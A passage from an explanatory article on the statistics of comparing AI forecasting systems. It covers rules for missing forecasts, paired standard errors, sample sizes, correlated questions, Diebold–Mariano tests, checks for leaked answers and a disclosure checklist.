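ForecastBench instead fills missing forecasts with 50%, according to Dominus, and lists only models that answered at least 95% of the questions. If Y missed 5% of the questions in each group, this rule would raise its adjusted score from 0.138 to 0.144 and remove nearly half its lead. The penalty is largest on questions with an obvious answer. On a question that almost any forecaster would put at 5%, a missing forecast scores 0.25, while a forecast of 5% would score about 0.05 on average.

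In its FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores relative to the other bots, so a skipped question counts as zero, the average for the field. In spring 2026, two bots that answered 137 and 51 of the 297 questions would have placed in the top five by average score but finished 21st and 41st. Their high averages could easily have been luck, and the rule encourages developers to answer more questions. But skipping questions keeps a bot's total closer to zero, which can lower a good bot's rank and raise a bad bot's.

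None of these rules is fair in every case, so the tester should choose one in advance and report how many forecasts each system missed in each group. Technical failures are worth rerunning if the system can still answer with the same information. Refusals are part of the system's behavior, and users would encounter them too. If Y led when the tester dropped missing forecasts but trailed when they were filled in with 50%, the report should give both results.

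One system may also have no forecasts in a group. Suppose Y had none in the 1–7-day group. Its average over the other two groups would be 0.165, which looks worse than X's average of 0.150 over all three. But X's average over the same two groups is 0.180, so Y leads by 0.015. The tester should leave the empty group out for both systems and limit the claim to forecasts 8–90 days ahead. Merging the empty group with its neighbor would again give the two systems different mixes of shorter- and longer-range forecasts.

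### How much of the lead could be luck

Some of Y's lead of 0.012 could come from the particular questions in the test. To find out how much, the tester subtracts Y's Brier score from X's on each shared question and looks at how widely those differences vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired method because systems tend to find the same questions hard. Subtracting removes most of the variation they share:

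variance of the difference = variance of X's scores + variance of Y's scores − 2 × their covariance.

If each system's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.72, the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. Without correlation, it would be 0.28. These values are realistic. The confidence intervals that Li, Li and Cong report for five pairs of models imply standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.21 for the differences, and the squared errors of their four Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75 on newer questions.

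Each group has its own number of pairs, n, so the standard error of the adjusted lead is

√(Σ weight² × 0.15² ÷ n) = 0.024,

with n equal to ten, 30 and ten. Y's lead is only half a standard error. An unpaired comparison of all 200 forecasts would have a standard error of 0.037, so the paired comparison is more precise even though it uses half as many forecasts.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For a test that wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and that detects a true difference of size δ 80% of the time, the formula reduces to

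n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences ÷ δ².

With a standard deviation of 0.15 and δ = 0.012, this gives about 1,225 questions, which the tester should divide equally among the three groups. The number would be about 920 with a standard deviation of 0.13 and 2,400 with 0.21. An unpaired comparison would need about 4,360 questions for each system. With the 50 pairs in the example, the tester could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.07, nearly six times Y's lead.

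Running each system several times on every question and averaging its scores can reduce the number of questions needed. (Averaging its probabilities instead would create a different and usually better forecaster.) If a third of the variance in the score differences comes from variation between runs, five runs per question reduce the requirement from 1,225 questions to about 900. More runs could not reduce it below about 820, because the rest of the variance comes from the questions.

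A leaderboard with more than two systems also needs a correction for the number of comparisons. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. Software such as *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across every pair, including those a tester might otherwise leave out of the report.

### When many questions depend on a few events

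These calculations treat the 50 questions as independent. Suppose they actually concern only ten events, such as one election or one central bank meeting, with five questions on each. If the score differences on questions about the same event have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average increases by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3.

The 50 questions then provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. Detecting a lead of 0.012 would take about 3,675 questions on 735 events, or about 1,225 questions if each were about a different event.

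The increase can be just as large in real tests. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests with groups of related questions. Allowing for the groups made the standard error three times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. The tester can't tell in advance how large the increase will be. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small.

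Resampling, or bootstrapping, is a common way to calculate an interval. In the simplest version, the tester draws 50 questions at random with replacement from the 50 shared ones, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates Y's adjusted lead on that sample. The tester repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To allow for shared events, the tester draws whole events instead of single questions, keeping all of an event's questions and forecast dates together, even across lead-time groups.

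Resampling requires a reasonable number of events. Suppose each event in the example falls within one lead-time group, with two in the shortest, six in the middle and two in the longest. Resampling two events can produce only three different results (the first event twice, the second twice, or one of each), so the interval would be unreliable. The table uses the assumed variance instead.

| Lead time | Pairs | Events | X | Y | Y's lead | Standard error |
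|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 days | 10 | 2 | 0.090 | 0.085 | 0.005 | 0.082 |
| 8–30 days | 30 | 6 | 0.150 | 0.140 | 0.010 | 0.047 |
| 31–90 days | 10 | 2 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.020 | 0.082 |
| Equal weights | 50 | 10 | 0.150 | 0.138 | 0.012 | 0.042 |

The 95% interval for the adjusted lead runs from −0.07 to +0.09. The data don't show which system is better and are compatible with a large lead for either.

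Someone also has to decide which questions share an event. Metaculus once asked which countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox, with a separate question for each of 15 countries. If the virus spread, many answers would be "yes", and if it stayed contained, most would be "no". Metaculus argues that such a set is worth more than one question but fewer than 15. For a group of N logically related questions, it gives each one a weight of

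log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1).

Three questions then count as 1.5, and 15 would count as 3.75. The formula is based on a judgement about how related questions usually behave, whereas resampling by event uses the correlation in the actual scores. The weights are more practical when there are too few events to resample. They also show how unstable rankings can be. When Metaculus applied its weights, one bot rose from 13th place to sixth, and another fell from 18th to 36th even though it had answered more than 100 questions.

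Benchmarks that run in rounds have a further problem, since forecasts made a week apart about events three months away depend on much of the same news. Economists compare series of forecasts with the Diebold–Mariano test. It takes the average score difference in each round, then divides the overall average, d, by a standard error that allows for correlation between rounds:

test statistic = d ÷ √(V ÷ T),

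where T is the number of rounds and V is the variance of the differences plus twice their covariances at gaps of one round, two rounds and so on. Suppose there are 50 weekly rounds, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, and their correlations are 0.6 one week apart, 0.3 two weeks apart and 0.1 three weeks apart. If the tester ignores the correlations, a lead of 0.012 is 1.7 standard errors. If the tester includes them, it is only one.

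*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) shows that the test becomes less able to detect real differences as this correlation increases, so it can fail to separate a good forecast from a naive one. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) extends the test to forecasts that are correlated both over time and across subjects, such as forecasts for many countries during the global financial crisis. A benchmark with many questions in each round has both kinds of correlation.

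### Checking whether leaks could explain the lead

Even a lead that is too large to be luck could come from leaked information. The tester can calculate how many of Y's questions would have to be affected:

share of questions needed = lead ÷ improvement from a leak.

In the experiment by El Lahib and colleagues, pages that strongly leaked the answer improved the average Brier score by 0.134. If leaks helped Y that much and X had none, leaks on about 9% of Y's questions in each group would account for its entire lead of 0.012. If leaks improved the score by only 0.05, they would have to affect 24% of Y's questions. Leaks that help both systems equally don't affect the difference between them, so the tester should compare the two systems' leak rates.

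The 9% applies only if leaks are spread evenly across the groups. Under equal weights, each of Y's ten forecasts in the shortest group counts six times as much as each of its 60 in the longest. Suppose Y found the answers to three of those ten questions and scored zero on them. Without those three forecasts, its score for the group would be about 0.121 instead of 0.085, which is enough to erase the overall lead.

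A single surprising outcome could have a larger effect. If Y would otherwise have given 10% to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.81 on that question, finding the answer would improve its adjusted score by up to 0.027, more than twice its lead. In El Lahib and colleagues' experiment, the median score improved from 0.102 to 0.014, a smaller gain than the average, which suggests that much of the average gain came from questions the model would otherwise have gotten badly wrong.

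An audit can rule out a leak rate of 9% only if it covers enough questions. If 9% of Y's questions had leaks, a random sample of 20 would include no leaked questions about 15% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 9%, the tester would have to check at least 32 questions and find no relevant leak, assuming the audit catches every leak.

### What to disclose

A reader should be able to repeat these checks from the published report. For X and Y, that requires the forecasts and outcomes for each question, or at least the last results table and the dates and rules behind it. The report should also state whether the systems could see other people's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues cite a Manifold question about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning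 since May 2023, so a model could have picked up their forecasts through training or search.

| A fair report discloses | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Forecast date and scheduled close for every question | The report gives only the month of the test, or counts lead time back from the actual resolution |
| Stated cutoff and release date of every model | The table lists model names without dates, or some questions resolved before a model's release |
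| Search rules, including the retrieval cutoff and any access to market prices | The report says only that systems "had search" |
| Leak audit, with the share of affected questions for each system | The report relies on a search engine's date filter, or gives a leak rate only per page |
| Results by lead time, with the number of questions and the weights | Each system has a single average, and the systems answered different numbers of questions |
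| Missing forecasts and the rule for handling them | Every system has the same number of scored questions, with no mention of failures or refusals |
| Reference forecast and the time it was taken | The report says that a system "beat the market" without saying when it recorded the price |
| Intervals for the differences between systems, with the number of separate events | The ranking depends on the third decimal place, or the intervals treat all questions as independent |
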